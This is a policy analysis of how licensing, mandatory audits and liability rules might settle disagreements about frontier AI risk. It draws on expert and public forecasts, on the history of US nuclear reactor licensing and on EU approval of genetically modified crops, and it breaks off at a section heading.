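# What licensing, audits and liability can and cannot settle about frontier AI

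## The disagreements, the three legal instruments, and what it means to settle a question

Frontier AI systems are the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time and the products that companies build on them. A few firms develop them, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. Researchers, forecasters, politicians, voters and the firms themselves disagree about how dangerous the systems are, which designs are acceptable, and whether anyone should slow the work down. Legislatures that want to intervene mostly use three legal instruments. A license requires a developer to get official permission first, a mandatory audit has an outside party check the developer or its product, and a liability rule determines when a developer must pay for harm. Governments have long applied these instruments to reactors, crops, aircraft and weedkillers, often while experts still disagreed. That history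 is probably the best evidence of how the instruments would affect the disagreements about AI.

Some of the people calling for slower AI development run the companies building it. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published an essay urging a slower pace, and Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk of xAI agreed with him. President Donald Trump called the idea that AI will take over and destroy the world a "hoax", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* Senator Bernie Sanders wants a permanent ban on "superintelligence", roughly any system that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance.

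### What experts and the public expect

The Forecasting Research Institute has surveyed experts about AI since June 2025 through its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which includes AI scientists, industry figures, economists and policy researchers. The institute also surveys "superforecasters" (people with an unusually accurate record on geopolitical questions) and a sample of the American public. The experts spent a median of 44 minutes on each of the first three surveys, according to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025).

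*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) gives the current forecasts, from April and May 2026, of when artificial general intelligence (AGI) will arrive. Its definition of AGI is demanding. A commercial system must outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labor. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree, before 2100, that such a system exists. If that happens, the median expert gives a 25% chance that it happens by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. For superforecasters, the 50% date was 2047. A system could do serious damage long before it met this definition, so 2050 is a poor guide to when the danger starts.

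In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), a survey from May and June, most experts thought it more likely than not that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. Experts and superforecasters both gave even odds that such an event, if it occurs, will come by 2035. They gave much lower probabilities for a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity within five years, and those probabilities depend heavily on the speed of AI progress. The median expert put the chance of an AI catastrophe of that size by 2100 at 2% if progress to 2030 is slow and 10% if it is rapid.

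The two surveys also show how far the public stands from the experts:

| Forecast | Experts | Superforecasters | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of an AI event with 50+ deaths or $100bn damage by 2050 (median) | 62% | 70% | 35% |
| Share expecting AI's effect on the US over 20 years to be positive | 57.5% | 69.8% | 42.0% |
| Year when AI completes 8-hour software tasks with 80% success (median) | 2030 | 2028 | 2037 |

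Members of the public are less likely than experts to expect an AI disaster, and also less likely to expect AI to do good overall. These views are compatible, since someone can expect accidents and still expect AI to do good overall. The public seems to expect less of AI in general, with slower progress, fewer disasters and smaller benefits. These findings may not represent the public well, because the panel's public group consists largely of unusually engaged survey participants, though the institute reweighted the group to match the population.

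Other samples of experts give more alarming numbers, so a legislator can find an expert estimate to support most positions. Wording explains part of the spread. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, between 38% and 51%, depending on how the question was phrased, gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, he objected that many of the questions came "from the AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". A more recent press release, *Preprint warns of catastrophic AI risks if no action is taken*, reports that experts rated 18 of 24 AI risks as more than 10% likely to turn catastrophic if nobody acts over the next five years, and 5 of 24 if governments and firms take pragmatic precautions.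 But "catastrophic" there includes a loss of $100 billion with no deaths.

Ordinary polls show that the public is wary of AI. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) reports a September 2026 AP-NORC poll in which 64% of Americans said AI was developing "too fast". CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that most voters in the November midterms saw AI doing more harm than good.

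The number lawyers and lobbyists now quote comes from NBC's exit poll in the same election, where 56% of voters called AI and data centers a crucial (23%) or major (33%) factor in their vote for Congress. It is weaker evidence than it looks, because answers to such questions depend on the wording. *Data Center Doldrums* (Lundry, 2026) describes an experiment by the polling firm TrueDot.ai, in a survey that OpenAI paid for. TrueDot asked a random half of its sample how much candidates' positions on data centers influenced their vote, and 57% answered "a lot" or "some". It asked the other half first whether those positions had influenced them at all, and asked how much only if they said yes. Of everyone in that second half, 33% answered "a lot" or "some". OpenAI had an obvious interest in a low number, but because the split was random, the 24-point difference comes from the wording.

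Commentators still disagree about what the election meant. In NBC's October poll, only 3% named AI data centers as the country's most important issue. Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026) counters that nobody would have named them in 2024. Adam Kovacevich, who runs the tech policy group Chamber of Progress, called talk of an AI election "just wish-casting" in Nazzaro and Frazin's *Voters fiercely reject data centers*. The reasons people give for opposing data centers are more informative than the argument over salience. In Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026), the people who ran an August survey of 1,000 adults report that 65% opposed a data center in their community. Asked to explain in their own words, 28% of respondents raised the environment and 13% voiced distrust of AI or its industry. So the election is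 good evidence that Americans do not want to live beside data centers, but little evidence of what they think about engineered pandemics or loss of control over AI.

### Four kinds of dispute

Evidence could resolve some of these disagreements. METR, which measures AI capabilities, estimates how long a software task can be, in hours of skilled human work, before a model's success rate drops below 80%. In April 2026 the best score was 1.5 hours, and the median expert on the panel expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year. The Forecasting Research Institute noted that on May 8, while the survey was still open, METR published a figure of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. Later measurements will show which forecasters were wrong.

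Other disputes are about facts, but evidence cannot settle them in time to be useful. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters estimated the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths, and how language models might change it. Researchers can test what a model knows about viruses, but it is harder to infer from a test score how often epidemics will occur. Suppose one camp puts the risk at 0.5% a year and another at 2%. Ten years without an epidemic would be likely on either view (about 95% and 82% respectively), so they would barely favor the lower estimate, and the models in question would be long obsolete by then.

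People can also agree on the probability and still disagree about how much risk is acceptable, and for whom. Amodei said in 2025 that he saw a one-in-four chance of AI's future going "really, really badly", and his company continues to build frontier models. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, told AP that the race to superintelligence was comparable to Russian roulette. More data on the odds would not necessarily lead the two men to agree, since a person who expects enormous benefits can accept odds that horrify someone else. Developers now mostly set their own risk acceptance criteria, the stated tests for deciding whether a remaining risk is low enough to go ahead. What people accept can also depend on who is exposed. In a Stockton University poll that Lundry cites, New Jersey voters split 40% to 40% on data centers nationally, but 52% opposed them in New Jersey and 65% opposed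 them in their own town.

The last kind of dispute is over who should decide, and people can object to who made a decision even when they think it correct. Trump favors "self-policing" by the companies. Members of Congress have drafted bills that would let federal officials intervene, but they have not agreed on whether a federal law should override the rules states are already passing. Voters care about this too. In the TrueDot survey, 28% said that "politicians aren't listening" affected their vote, while 23% cited the data centers themselves.

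### How a license, an audit and a liability rule work

Under a licensing regime, an activity is illegal until an official body permits it. The developer applies before it builds or sells. The agency judges the application against a standard in the statute or its own rules, mostly using the applicant's own data, since nobody else has the product yet. The applicant carries the burden of proof, so if the agency is unsure, it can refuse, ask for more evidence, or attach conditions. The agency can later suspend or withdraw the license, but it usually has to justify that change itself. The applicant, and often its opponents, can challenge the agency's decisions in court. Judges tend to review whether the agency stayed within the law and gave adequate reasons, and they seldom reassess the science.

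A mandatory audit leaves the activity legal but requires the firm to have an outside party compare the firm or its product with stated criteria, on a schedule or before a launch. The auditor uses whatever documents, interviews and system logs it can get, and sometimes runs its own tests of the model. The firm has to open its files and show that it complies, and the auditor needs enough evidence to sign an opinion. A bad result seldom stops the activity by itself. Depending on the statute, the firm must fix the problem, publish the finding or pay a fine, and under stricter schemes it loses a certificate it needs to sell its product.

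The value of an audit depends heavily on who picks and pays the auditor and who writes the criteria. Many AI developers publish a safety framework, which describes how they will assess and manage severe risks from their models. An auditor can usefully report whether a developer followed its own framework, but the framework itself may be too lax. One pending federal bill would combine licensing with audits by having a Commerce Department official license the auditing organizations, according to WLRN.

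A liability rule applies after someone gets hurt, although the prospect of a lawsuit may change a firm's behavior earlier. The injured person sues, and in American injury cases a jury often decides the facts. The plaintiff typically has to show that, more likely than not, the developer was careless or the product was defective, and that this caused the injury. One kind of defect is a design defect, a flaw in the design of a whole product line. Evidence comes from expert witnesses on both sides and from the company's internal documents, which the plaintiff's lawyers can demand before trial. If the plaintiff wins, the company pays, up to the limit of its assets and insurance. If the plaintiff loses, the company pays nothing, but the jury has not found that the product is safe, and the next plaintiff can often put much the same question to another jury. Most suits end before a verdict because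 the parties agree on a payment, so nobody rules on anything. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes bills now before Congress that would let victims of hacking by AI agents sue the developers and operators.

The burden of proof matters most when nobody can prove anything. In the dispute over language models and epidemics, for example, a developer who needs a license with a demanding standard cannot show that the risk is low enough, so the model stays unreleased. The bill known as the FRONTIER Act would instead give an official an emergency power to suspend a model that "presents an imminent catastrophic risk". The official cannot show that the model meets that standard, so it stays on the market. An auditor can confirm that the developer ran the tests it was supposed to run, but the risk remains as uncertain as before. Under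 a liability rule, no injured person has a claim until there is an epidemic, and then the victims have to trace it to the model. When a legislature picks an instrument, it is therefore also picking what happens when the risk is unknown.

Preemption and safe harbors affect how the three instruments interact. In the United States, preemption occurs when federal law displaces state law, including state injury claims. A safe harbor protects a firm from liability if it meets a stated condition, such as certification. Congress could use either one to let an agency's approval or an auditor's certificate block lawsuits, so a weak initial check would leave injured people without a remedy.

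### Four senses of "settle"

When people say that an agency or a court settled a question, they may mean quite different things:

1. The decision binds the parties. The license issues, the fine falls due, the company pays. Legal finality is the point at which nobody can appeal any longer, whether or not anyone is persuaded.
2. The decision establishes a fact. The process turned up evidence good enough that people who were not parties, including some who expected the opposite, now rely on it.
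3. The decision fixes a standard. The next developer can tell in advance what test its product must meet, even if the facts about that product remain open.
4. The decision wins acceptance. The losers stop fighting it in court, at the ballot box or in the market. They may still think it wrong, so long as they treat it as legitimate.

Any one of these can happen without the others. Suppose a jury finds that a chatbot's design caused a user's injury, and the company has no appeals left. The verdict is binding, so the company must pay. But it is weak as a finding of fact, because it rests on evidence about one user and a more-likely-than-not threshold, and a jury in another state may find the opposite. It may also set no standard, because juries usually don't give reasons and the next developer can't tell which design would have passed. And the company may pay while still denying every allegation.

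Acceptance is the hardest of the four for a legislature to supply, and its absence can undo a legally valid decision. In February 2026 the city council of Wilmington, Ohio, rezoned about 546 acres for data centers. Residents collected enough signatures to force a vote, and in November, by Lundry's account, they overturned all four rezonings by about 80%. The developer's deal had reportedly collapsed over the summer, so there was probably no project left to stop, which suggests that the voters objected to the council's decision as much as to the buildings.

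## Nuclear reactor licensing in the United States

Building or operating a commercial nuclear reactor in the United States requires a federal license. Congress laid the basis for this requirement in the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, when the country had no commercial power reactors and engineers had almost no accident record to learn from. Regulators therefore had to decide whether reactors were safe enough long before anyone could measure how often they fail. They eventually licensed more than a hundred, but most of the disagreement about the danger persisted.

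### From application to appeal

The Act's test is whether a reactor will provide "adequate protection to the health and safety of the public". According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's (NRC) *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy* (2025), Congress never defined the phrase and left that job to the Atomic Energy Commission and later to the NRC. The early regulators made pessimistic assumptions about a set of hypothetical accidents and required designs that could cope with them, with several layers of protection in case one failed. If a plant passed, they declared "reasonable assurance" that it posed no undue risk, without calculating the odds of an accident or quantifying the risk that remained.

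An applicant submits a safety analysis of its design and site. NRC engineers check it, send back questions, and write their own evaluation. The staff also prepare an environmental impact statement, and the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a panel of outside experts, gives a separate opinion. Most plants running today went through this review twice, once for a construction permit and again for an operating license, though companies can now apply for both together.

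Neighbors, states and advocacy groups can ask for a hearing. They have to file specific objections, called contentions, and a licensing board (usually a lawyer and two technical experts) decides which ones it will hear. The board takes evidence on those and rules. The loser can appeal to the NRC's commissioners, whom the president appoints, and then to a federal court. In 1987, one such court ruled that the NRC may not consider cost when it decides what adequate protection requires, though it may when it considers improvements beyond that level.

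### Questions that science cannot answer

In *Science and Trans-Science* (1972), the physicist Alvin Weinberg argued that hearings like these were often about "trans-scientific" questions, which are questions of fact that can be stated in scientific language but that science cannot answer. Weinberg was not an opponent of nuclear power. He ran Oak Ridge National Laboratory and had helped develop the light-water reactor, the type that most plants use.

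His first example was low-dose radiation. Experiments had shown that 30 roentgens of X-rays double the natural mutation rate in mice. If the harm is proportional to the dose all the way down to zero, an assumption now called the linear no-threshold model, then 150 millirems would raise the mutation rate by half a percent. That dose is a little under the yearly public exposure that standard-setting bodies accepted at the time. Detecting this increase with 95% confidence would take about 8 billion mice. At 60% confidence it would take 195 million, which is still impractical. The results might also not apply to people.

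The other example was a catastrophic reactor accident. Engineers can list the sequences of failures that would cause one, look up how often each component breaks, and multiply. Weinberg distrusted the result because nobody can prove that the list is complete. Nobody can check it directly either. If the calculated probability is one in 10 million per reactor per year, an experimenter would have to run 1,000 reactors for 10,000 years to expect one accident.

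Both kinds of question can come up in the same accident. Weinberg asked what would happen if every safety rod in a boiling-water reactor failed just as the turbine tripped. Engineers agreed that the result would be a catastrophe unless the plant had further defenses, but they disagreed about whether all the rods could ever fail together, and no experiment would settle the question.

Weinberg wanted scientists to answer the questions science could answer and politicians to decide questions of value. For trans-scientific questions, which fell into neither group, he favored adversarial hearings, because cross-examination can force experts to admit where their knowledge ends. He complained that in a bitter dispute over low-level radiation, neither side would admit that the question could not be resolved. The law professor Harold Green had less faith in hearings, arguing that the public's representatives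 usually knew less than the applicant's and that the regulator's staff sided with the applicant. Weinberg replied that applicants, frustrated by the staff's slow and painstaking reviews, did not think the staff was on their side.

A letter in the same journal, also headed *Science and Trans-Science*, pointed out that Weinberg had mixed questions that science can never answer with questions it cannot answer yet. The distinction matters for licensing because it may be worth delaying a decision if the answer is coming. But a board can rule in either case, because it only has to find that the evidence gives reasonable assurance, and it can do so without knowing the true probability of an accident.

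### The attempt to calculate the odds

In 1975 the NRC published the Reactor Safety Study, usually called WASH-1400. Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at MIT, led the work. His team traced sequences of equipment failures and operator mistakes, then estimated the probability of each sequence and how many people the escaping radioactivity would harm.

Weinberg reviewed the results in *Science and Its Limits*, a chapter from the mid-1980s. The median estimate for a core melt, in which the reactor's fuel overheats and melts, was 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year (one reactor running for one year). The worst accident in the study had a probability of one in a billion per reactor-year. It would cause an estimated 3,300 early deaths, 45,000 early illnesses and 1,500 delayed cancers a year among 10 million exposed people. Nearly all of those cancers came from doses so low that scientists could not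 reliably estimate the risk, so the cancer estimate depended on both of Weinberg's trans-scientific questions, the probability of a very rare accident and the effect of very low doses of radiation.

The executive summary of the Reactor Safety Study presented its results with much more certainty than the method allowed. It stated that 100 reactors were about as likely as meteors to kill 1,000 people in a single event. In 1978 a review group commissioned by the NRC and led by the physicist Harold Lewis endorsed the general method but could not tell whether the study's probabilities were too high or too low. The group concluded that the study had greatly understated its uncertainty. The NRC withdrew its endorsement of the executive summary in January 1979. Two months later, the core of the second reactor at Three Mile Island, in Pennsylvania, partly melted.

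By then light-water reactors had run for only about 700 reactor-years. Rasmussen's median estimate implied a roughly 3% chance of a meltdown that early. But he thought his estimate might be wrong by a factor of 10 in either direction, and the pessimistic end of that range (one meltdown in 2,000 reactor-years) implied a chance of about 30%. So the meltdown made his median look bad but was compatible with his range.

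Weinberg expected operating experience to shrink the uncertainty. After Three Mile Island, the world's light-water reactors ran for another 1,500 reactor-years without a meltdown, which would have had only a 22% chance if the true rate were one per 1,000 reactor-years. In 2011 a tsunami led to meltdowns in three reactors at Fukushima, Japan. This kind of arithmetic treats each reactor as a separate trial, so it is hard to apply to an accident in which a single wave disabled all three.

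Risk estimates for individual plants can also vary widely without any change to the plant. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group often critical of the industry, compared Sequoyah and Watts Bar, two Tennessee plants with the same design and owner. Watts Bar was originally estimated to be about 13 times more likely to have an accident, but recalculation reduced this to twice as likely. WASH-1400 was still useful to engineers because it identified small leaks and operator error as major dangers when regulators worried mainly about large pipe breaks. The Three Mile Island accident later involved both a small leak and operator error. The method seems better for finding a plant's weak points than for informing the public about its safety.

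### What the Supreme Court left to the regulator

Opponents of nuclear power also went to court, and three Supreme Court rulings limited what they could achieve there. Two concerned the same rule about radioactive waste. To avoid having every licensing board hear the same argument about waste disposal, the regulator estimated the environmental effects once, in a table, and told the boards to use it.

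The first version of the table came out of a hearing that allowed no cross-examination, and an appeals court found those procedures inadequate. The Supreme Court reversed without dissent in *Vermont Yankee Nuclear Power Corp. v. NRDC* (1978), holding that judges may not require more procedure from an agency than the statutes do. It added that Congress had decided to try nuclear power and that federal judges should not reopen that choice when reviewing a license. The Court did not decide whether the evidence supported the table.

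That question came back before the Supreme Court in *Baltimore Gas and Electric Co. v. NRDC* (1983). For the table, the NRC had assumed that permanently buried waste would release no radioactivity, while admitting that this was uncertain. The Court upheld the assumption, saying that courts must be at their "most deferential" when an agency makes predictions at the frontiers of science. The ruling allowed the NRC to use the zero-release assumption in licensing, but it provided no new evidence about how buried waste would behave. The country still has no permanent repository for its spent reactor fuel.

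In *Metropolitan Edison Co. v. People Against Nuclear Energy* (1983), the Supreme Court unanimously held that the NRC's environmental review did not have to consider psychological harm from the risk of a nuclear accident. The owner of Three Mile Island wanted to restart the undamaged reactor next to the one that had melted, and a residents' group argued that this would harm the psychological health of people living nearby. The Court accepted that the distress might be real. But it held that environmental law covers only effects closely caused by a change in the physical environment, and that distress about the risk of an accident is too remote. It said that people who objected to the policy should use the political process.

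### What a hearing leaves out

A British case shows how the same narrowing looks to objectors. In 1977 a judge, Roger Parker, heard 100 days of evidence on a plan to reprocess spent nuclear fuel at Windscale, in northwest England. He reduced the matter to three questions: whether Britain should reprocess this type of fuel at all, whether to do it at Windscale, and whether the plant should be big enough to take foreign fuel too. Opponents had ample opportunity to cross-examine the company's witnesses. Parker recommended approval, and Parliament agreed in 1978.

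The sociologist Brian Wynne took part as an objector and later wrote a book about the inquiry, *Rationality and Ritual* (1982). He argued that many opponents worried about where the nuclear industry was heading and whether its institutions deserved trust. Parker treated the case as a decision about one plant, to be made on the evidence. Objectors therefore had to turn their worries about the industry's future conduct into factual claims, which they usually could not prove, or else the worries looked like emotion. Wynne called the inquiry a ritual because its careful procedure made the outcome seem to follow from the facts alone, when it also depended on Parker's judgment about whom to trust.

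Wynne's thesis is hard to test because he was on the losing side, and anyone who loses a hearing can say it missed the real issue. A tribunal also has to narrow a dispute to decide it. Weinberg would have counted some of this narrowing as a benefit, because it makes people separate what they know from what they fear. But American licensing fits Wynne's description quite well. A board hears only specific contentions about a specific plant, and after *Vermont Yankee* and *Metropolitan Edison*, a neighbor who opposed nuclear power in general, or was simply afraid of it, had nothing to litigate.

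### Where the 0.1% came from

After Three Mile Island, the NRC tried to state openly how much risk it would accept. Its safety advisory committee proposed trial numerical criteria in 1980 and, according to the NRC history, saw choosing such criteria as a "predominantly social and political task". Under the final policy, published in 1986, the risk of prompt death from a reactor accident for an average person within a mile of a plant should not exceed 0.1% of the risk of death from all other accidents. For people within 10 miles, the risk of fatal cancer from the plant should not exceed 0.1% of the cancer risk from all other causes.

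With the round figures that the NRC has generally used for background risk, the goals work out like this:

| Cause of death | Background risk per person per year | 0.1% of that | In other words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accidents | 5 in 10,000 | 5 in 10 million | 1 in 2 million |
| Cancer | 2 in 1,000 | 2 in 1 million | 1 in 500,000 |

If 100,000 people lived within 10 miles of a plant that only just met the cancer goal, the plant would cause an average of one cancer death every five years. If a million people lived there, it would cause an average of two a year and still meet the goal, because the limit applies to the average risk per person, however many people live nearby.

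Nobody derived the 0.1% limit from evidence about reactors. The commissioners said it was low enough for people near a plant to have "no special concern", but added that a risk above 0.1% would not necessarily be significant. Others had proposed quite different limits. The Atomic Industrial Forum, an industry group, suggested 10 deaths per million people per year, and Chauncey Starr of the Electric Power Research Institute suggested an upper bound of 100 per million, about the level of risk that people accept in ordinary life. Americans now die in accidents more often than they did in 1986, largely because of drug overdoses, so recalculating the limit from today's accident death rate would allow reactors to be more dangerous.

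The NRC was cautious about using the goals. During a trial period that began in 1983, it barred anyone from litigating them in hearings, and under the 1986 policy they cannot be the sole basis for a licensing decision. It has mostly used them to judge whether its regulations are strict enough. This caution was probably sensible, since checking a plant against a risk of 1 in 2 million requires the kind of calculation that the Lewis group had criticized. Still, the NRC had published a risk acceptance criterion that people could dispute. A later section on the EU AI Act discusses who should set such criteria for AI.

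### Shoreham

The Long Island Lighting Company began building the Shoreham plant, on the north shore of Long Island, in the early 1970s and finished it in 1984. In June 1979, a few months after the accident at Three Mile Island, about 18,000 people demonstrated there and police arrested 571 of them. The accident also led the NRC to require evacuation planning for the area within 10 miles of a plant. In 1983 Suffolk County decided that no plan could get people out safely, and Governor Mario Cuomo backed the county.

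Federal law preempts state regulation of radiation safety, so neither government could ban the plant as too dangerous. But they could refuse to help plan an evacuation, and without a plan the company could not get a full license. In 1987 the NRC changed its rules to let a company submit its own plan and to allow licensing boards to assume that local officials would do their best in a real emergency, whatever they had said beforehand.

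The Nuclear Regulatory Commission granted the Shoreham plant a full-power license in April 1989. By then its owner had agreed to sell the plant to New York State for one dollar in return for rate increases, and the state intended to dismantle it. Shoreham had run only low-power tests. It cost about $6 billion, and Long Island's electricity customers ended up paying most of that.

No court struck down the Shoreham license. The opponents no longer needed a ruling from the NRC, because the governor was on their side and could make a deal with the owner. Joan Aron, in her 1998 history of the dispute, attributes the outcome to a collapse of public trust in the NRC and the industry, and also blames the company for continuing as the economics changed. The cost and the falling need for the plant's power make it hard to tell how much safety concerns affected the outcome. But the NRC's finding that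 an evacuation would work clearly did not persuade the people who would have had to evacuate.

### What licensing improved

The procedure produced more than paperwork. Weinberg noted that American reactors had containment shells, the heavy structures that hold in radioactivity after an accident, while Soviet pressurized-water reactors had until recently lacked them. He partly credited public debate for the difference. He also admitted that the influential advisory committee might explain it, and that American reactors now had safety system upon safety system.

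The clearest improvement came in routine emissions. The original rules allowed average doses of up to 170 millirems a year near a plant. While scientists argued over whether that was harmful, engineers learned to build reactors that emitted a hundredth as much or less, and the regulator began lowering the standard to match. The effect of 170 millirems on people was still unknown, but it mattered less once doses near plants were far below that level.

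A similar thing happened with emergency core cooling, the system that floods an overheating reactor with water. Small experiments in Idaho cast doubt on whether it would work, and opponents raised the results in licensing hearings. Weinberg worried that political pressure would force a bad decision before the experts had finished. The regulator held a long national hearing and tightened the requirements at the end of 1973.

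Licensing also lets a utility switch on a plant without waiting 10,000 years for the data. The license settles with legal finality whether the plant may operate, and because the utility bears the burden of proof, it has a reason to fix whatever worries the reviewers. Nobody knows what the same companies would have built without licensing, so it is difficult to estimate how much safer it made American reactors.

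### The radiation standard reopens

For about 50 years the NRC has required licensees to keep doses "as low as reasonably achievable" (ALARA), even when they are already under the legal limit. The requirement is based on the linear no-threshold model, which holds that every dose carries some risk, so avoiding any dose has some value. Experts still disagree about the model. Undark's *Of Science, Fear, and Nuclear Radiation* reports that a review of more than two dozen studies supported its use, while Carol Marcus, a nuclear medicine physician at UCLA, told the NRC in a petition that the model was "based on hogwash". The NRC reviewed the question from 2015 to 2021 and kept the model.

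President Trump reopened the question of radiation standards in May 2025 with the executive order *Ordering the Reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission*. He complained that the NRC had authorized only a fraction as many reactors since 1978 as the country had before. He told the agency to reconsider both the linear model of radiation risk and the rule that exposure be "as low as reasonably achievable" (ALARA), and to consider fixed limits instead.

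In July 2026, according to Mondaq's *NRC Proposes Overhaul Of Radiation Protection Framework* (2026), the NRC reaffirmed the linear model, concluding that the evidence does not support a threshold below which radiation is safe. But it proposed to drop ALARA, which it said had become too subjective, and to rely instead on dose limits plus precautions that increase as doses approach those limits.

In The Daily Record's *US nuclear power regulator proposes changing rule protecting people from radiation* (2026), NRC chairman Ho Nieh insisted that the agency was "not lowering the bar on our safety standards". Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists praised the NRC for standing by the science but accused it of exposing people to more radiation "just to save the nuclear industry money". The two men therefore agree, at least for regulatory purposes, about the effect that would take Weinberg's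 8 billion mice to measure, but disagree about how much a company should spend to avoid a small risk. Weinberg said in 1972 that the radiation debate would have been more sensible if people had treated it as a moral question from the start.

The limit for the general public is 100 millirems a year, according to KIRO 7's *As Trump boosts nuclear power, regulators seek to eliminate a longstanding radiation safety practice*. On a common version of the linear model, a year at that limit gives a person roughly a 50-in-a-million chance of an eventual fatal cancer. That is about 25 times the 1986 cancer goal, but the comparison is rough because the goal covers the average person within 10 miles and the limit covers the most exposed. The NRC expects actual doses to stay far below the limit, partly because work in high-radiation areas is slow and expensive, and the industry's trade association says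 the same. If they are right, the change will make little difference to anyone's health, but if doses gradually rise, the old argument about low-level radiation will matter again. In July the agency expected to finish the rule within months.

The NRC has been changing the licensing process too. In November 2026 it published a final rule that sorts contested hearings into three tracks with strict deadlines. It dropped a plan to make opponents argue the merits of an objection before a board had agreed to hear it, according to National Law Review's *Navigating Nuclear* (2026). Two weeks later the agency published a rule to cut back the work of the safety advisory committee, which had pressed it to adopt safety goals. The rule will take effect in February 2027 unless the NRC receives significant objections, according to The Vanguard USA's *NRC Narrows ACRS Reviews, Sets a Seven-Member Minimum*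 (2026). The committee would lose its power to recommend a new regulation and get a reply within 90 days. Its reviews would also no longer cover emergency planning outside the plant, the issue on which Suffolk County fought Shoreham.

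## Approval of genetically modified crops in the European Union

A genetically modified (GM) crop is a plant whose DNA scientists have altered in a laboratory, often by inserting a gene from another species. Most GM crops on the market survive a particular weedkiller or make a protein that kills insects. Nobody may sell or plant one in the European Union (EU) without authorization, so this is a licensing regime, like the one for American reactors. But while the NRC both reviews the science and issues the license, the EU splits these jobs. A separate body reviews the science, national governments vote on the result, and if they deadlock, the European Commission (the EU's executive, which now also supervises the most capable AI models) decides. They have deadlocked almost every time. European livestock eat a lot of imported GM soy, but European farmers grow hardly any GM crops, and the argument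 over these crops has gone on for nearly 30 years.

### From application to decision

The European Union's *Directive 2001/18/EC* covers the release of GM organisms into the environment, including planting. *Regulation (EC) No 1829/2003* covers GM food and animal feed, and a company can also use it to get permission to plant a crop that will be used as food or feed. An applicant under the Regulation must show that the food does not harm people, animals or the environment, does not mislead consumers, and is not nutritionally worse than the food it replaces.

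The company sends a national authority its studies, a method for detecting the crop and a monitoring plan. It must also explain why the food raises no ethical or religious concerns, or propose a label that mentions them. The European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) assesses the risks and aims to finish within six months, not counting time spent waiting for any further data it requests. The Commission then has three months to draft a decision and must explain any departure from EFSA's opinion.

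Officials from every member state vote on the draft in a committee and, if necessary, again in an appeal committee, which replaced an earlier vote by ministers. Approving or rejecting a crop requires a qualified majority, which is 55% of the states with 65% of the EU's population. If there is no qualified majority either way, the result is "no opinion" and the Commission decides. Before 2011, the rules then required the Commission to adopt its own draft. Since 2011 it "may" do so, but the European Commission's *Reviewing the decision-making process on genetically modified organisms (GMOs)* (2015) interprets the case law as requiring it to approve or reject the crop within a reasonable time. An authorization lasts ten years.

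Until 2015, a government that disliked an authorized crop could lawfully keep it out only by producing scientific evidence of a risk.

### The voting record

According to the European Commission, governments never reached a qualified majority for or against authorizing a genetically modified crop between the 2003 Regulation and its 2015 review. *EU Member States' Voting for Authorizing Genetically Engineered Crops* (Smart, Blum and Wesseler, 2015) reports one qualified majority in 61 committee ballots and none in 57 ballots at the higher level. Deadlock is rare elsewhere in EU policy. In 2012, only 82 of 1,946 committee votes ended in "no opinion".

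The table shows the main votes on planting. The first four counts come from the Commission and the last two from GMWatch, a site that campaigns against GM crops.

| Crop and year | For | Against | Abstained | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MON810 maize, 1998 | 10 | 1 | 4 | Approved |
| Amflora potato, 2007 | 10 | 11 | 6 | No opinion |
| 1507 and Bt11 maize, 2009 | 6 | 12 | 7 | No opinion |
| 1507 maize, 2014 | 5 | 19 | 4 | No opinion |
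| MON810 renewal, 2017 | 10 | 12 | 6 | No opinion |
| 1507 and Bt11 maize, 2017 | 8 | 13 | 7 | No opinion |

In the 2014 vote, 19 of the 28 governments opposed the crop but could not stop it. Countries then had weighted votes, and the opponents held 210 of the 352, short of the 260 needed to reject the application. Germany (29 votes) abstained, as did Belgium, the Czech Republic and Portugal (12 each). If Germany and any two of the others had voted no, the application would have failed. Mühlböck and Tosun (2017), in *How EU member states have tried and failed to reach agreement*, call abstention a softer form of approval, because it helps a crop get approved while letting the government deny that it made a decision.

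The details of the application hardly affected how governments voted. Smart and his coauthors built a statistical model to predict each vote. With only the voting country as input, it scored 0.44 on a measure of fit that runs from 0 to 1. Adding the year, the type of crop, the inserted trait, the intended use and the developer's home country raised the score only to 0.47. Mühlböck and Tosun found that ministers were less likely to vote yes if they came from green parties or from countries where the public was more worried. EFSA's opinions are specific to each crop, so they seem to have had little influence on the votes.

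The Commission used its casting vote freely for imports. By Smart and colleagues' count, it had authorized 61 GM crops for import and processing by 2015. Only one was still authorized for planting in the EU, compared with 115 in the United States. European farms import most of their protein feed, mainly from countries where about 90% of the soybeans are GM. Meat and milk from animals that ate GM feed do not need a label, but food made from GM crops does, and many shops avoid stocking it.

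The Commission delayed decisions on planting. The seed company Pioneer applied to have 1507 maize approved for planting in 2001, and in 2013 an EU court ruled that the Commission had unlawfully failed to act on the application. A company could therefore wait more than a decade without receiving even a refusal that it could appeal. The Commission did approve the Amflora potato in 2010, but the same court annulled that approval because the Commission had changed its drafts without sending them back to the committees. Years after the 2017 votes, MON810 was still the only GM crop that farmers in the EU could legally grow.

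### The moratorium and the trade ruling

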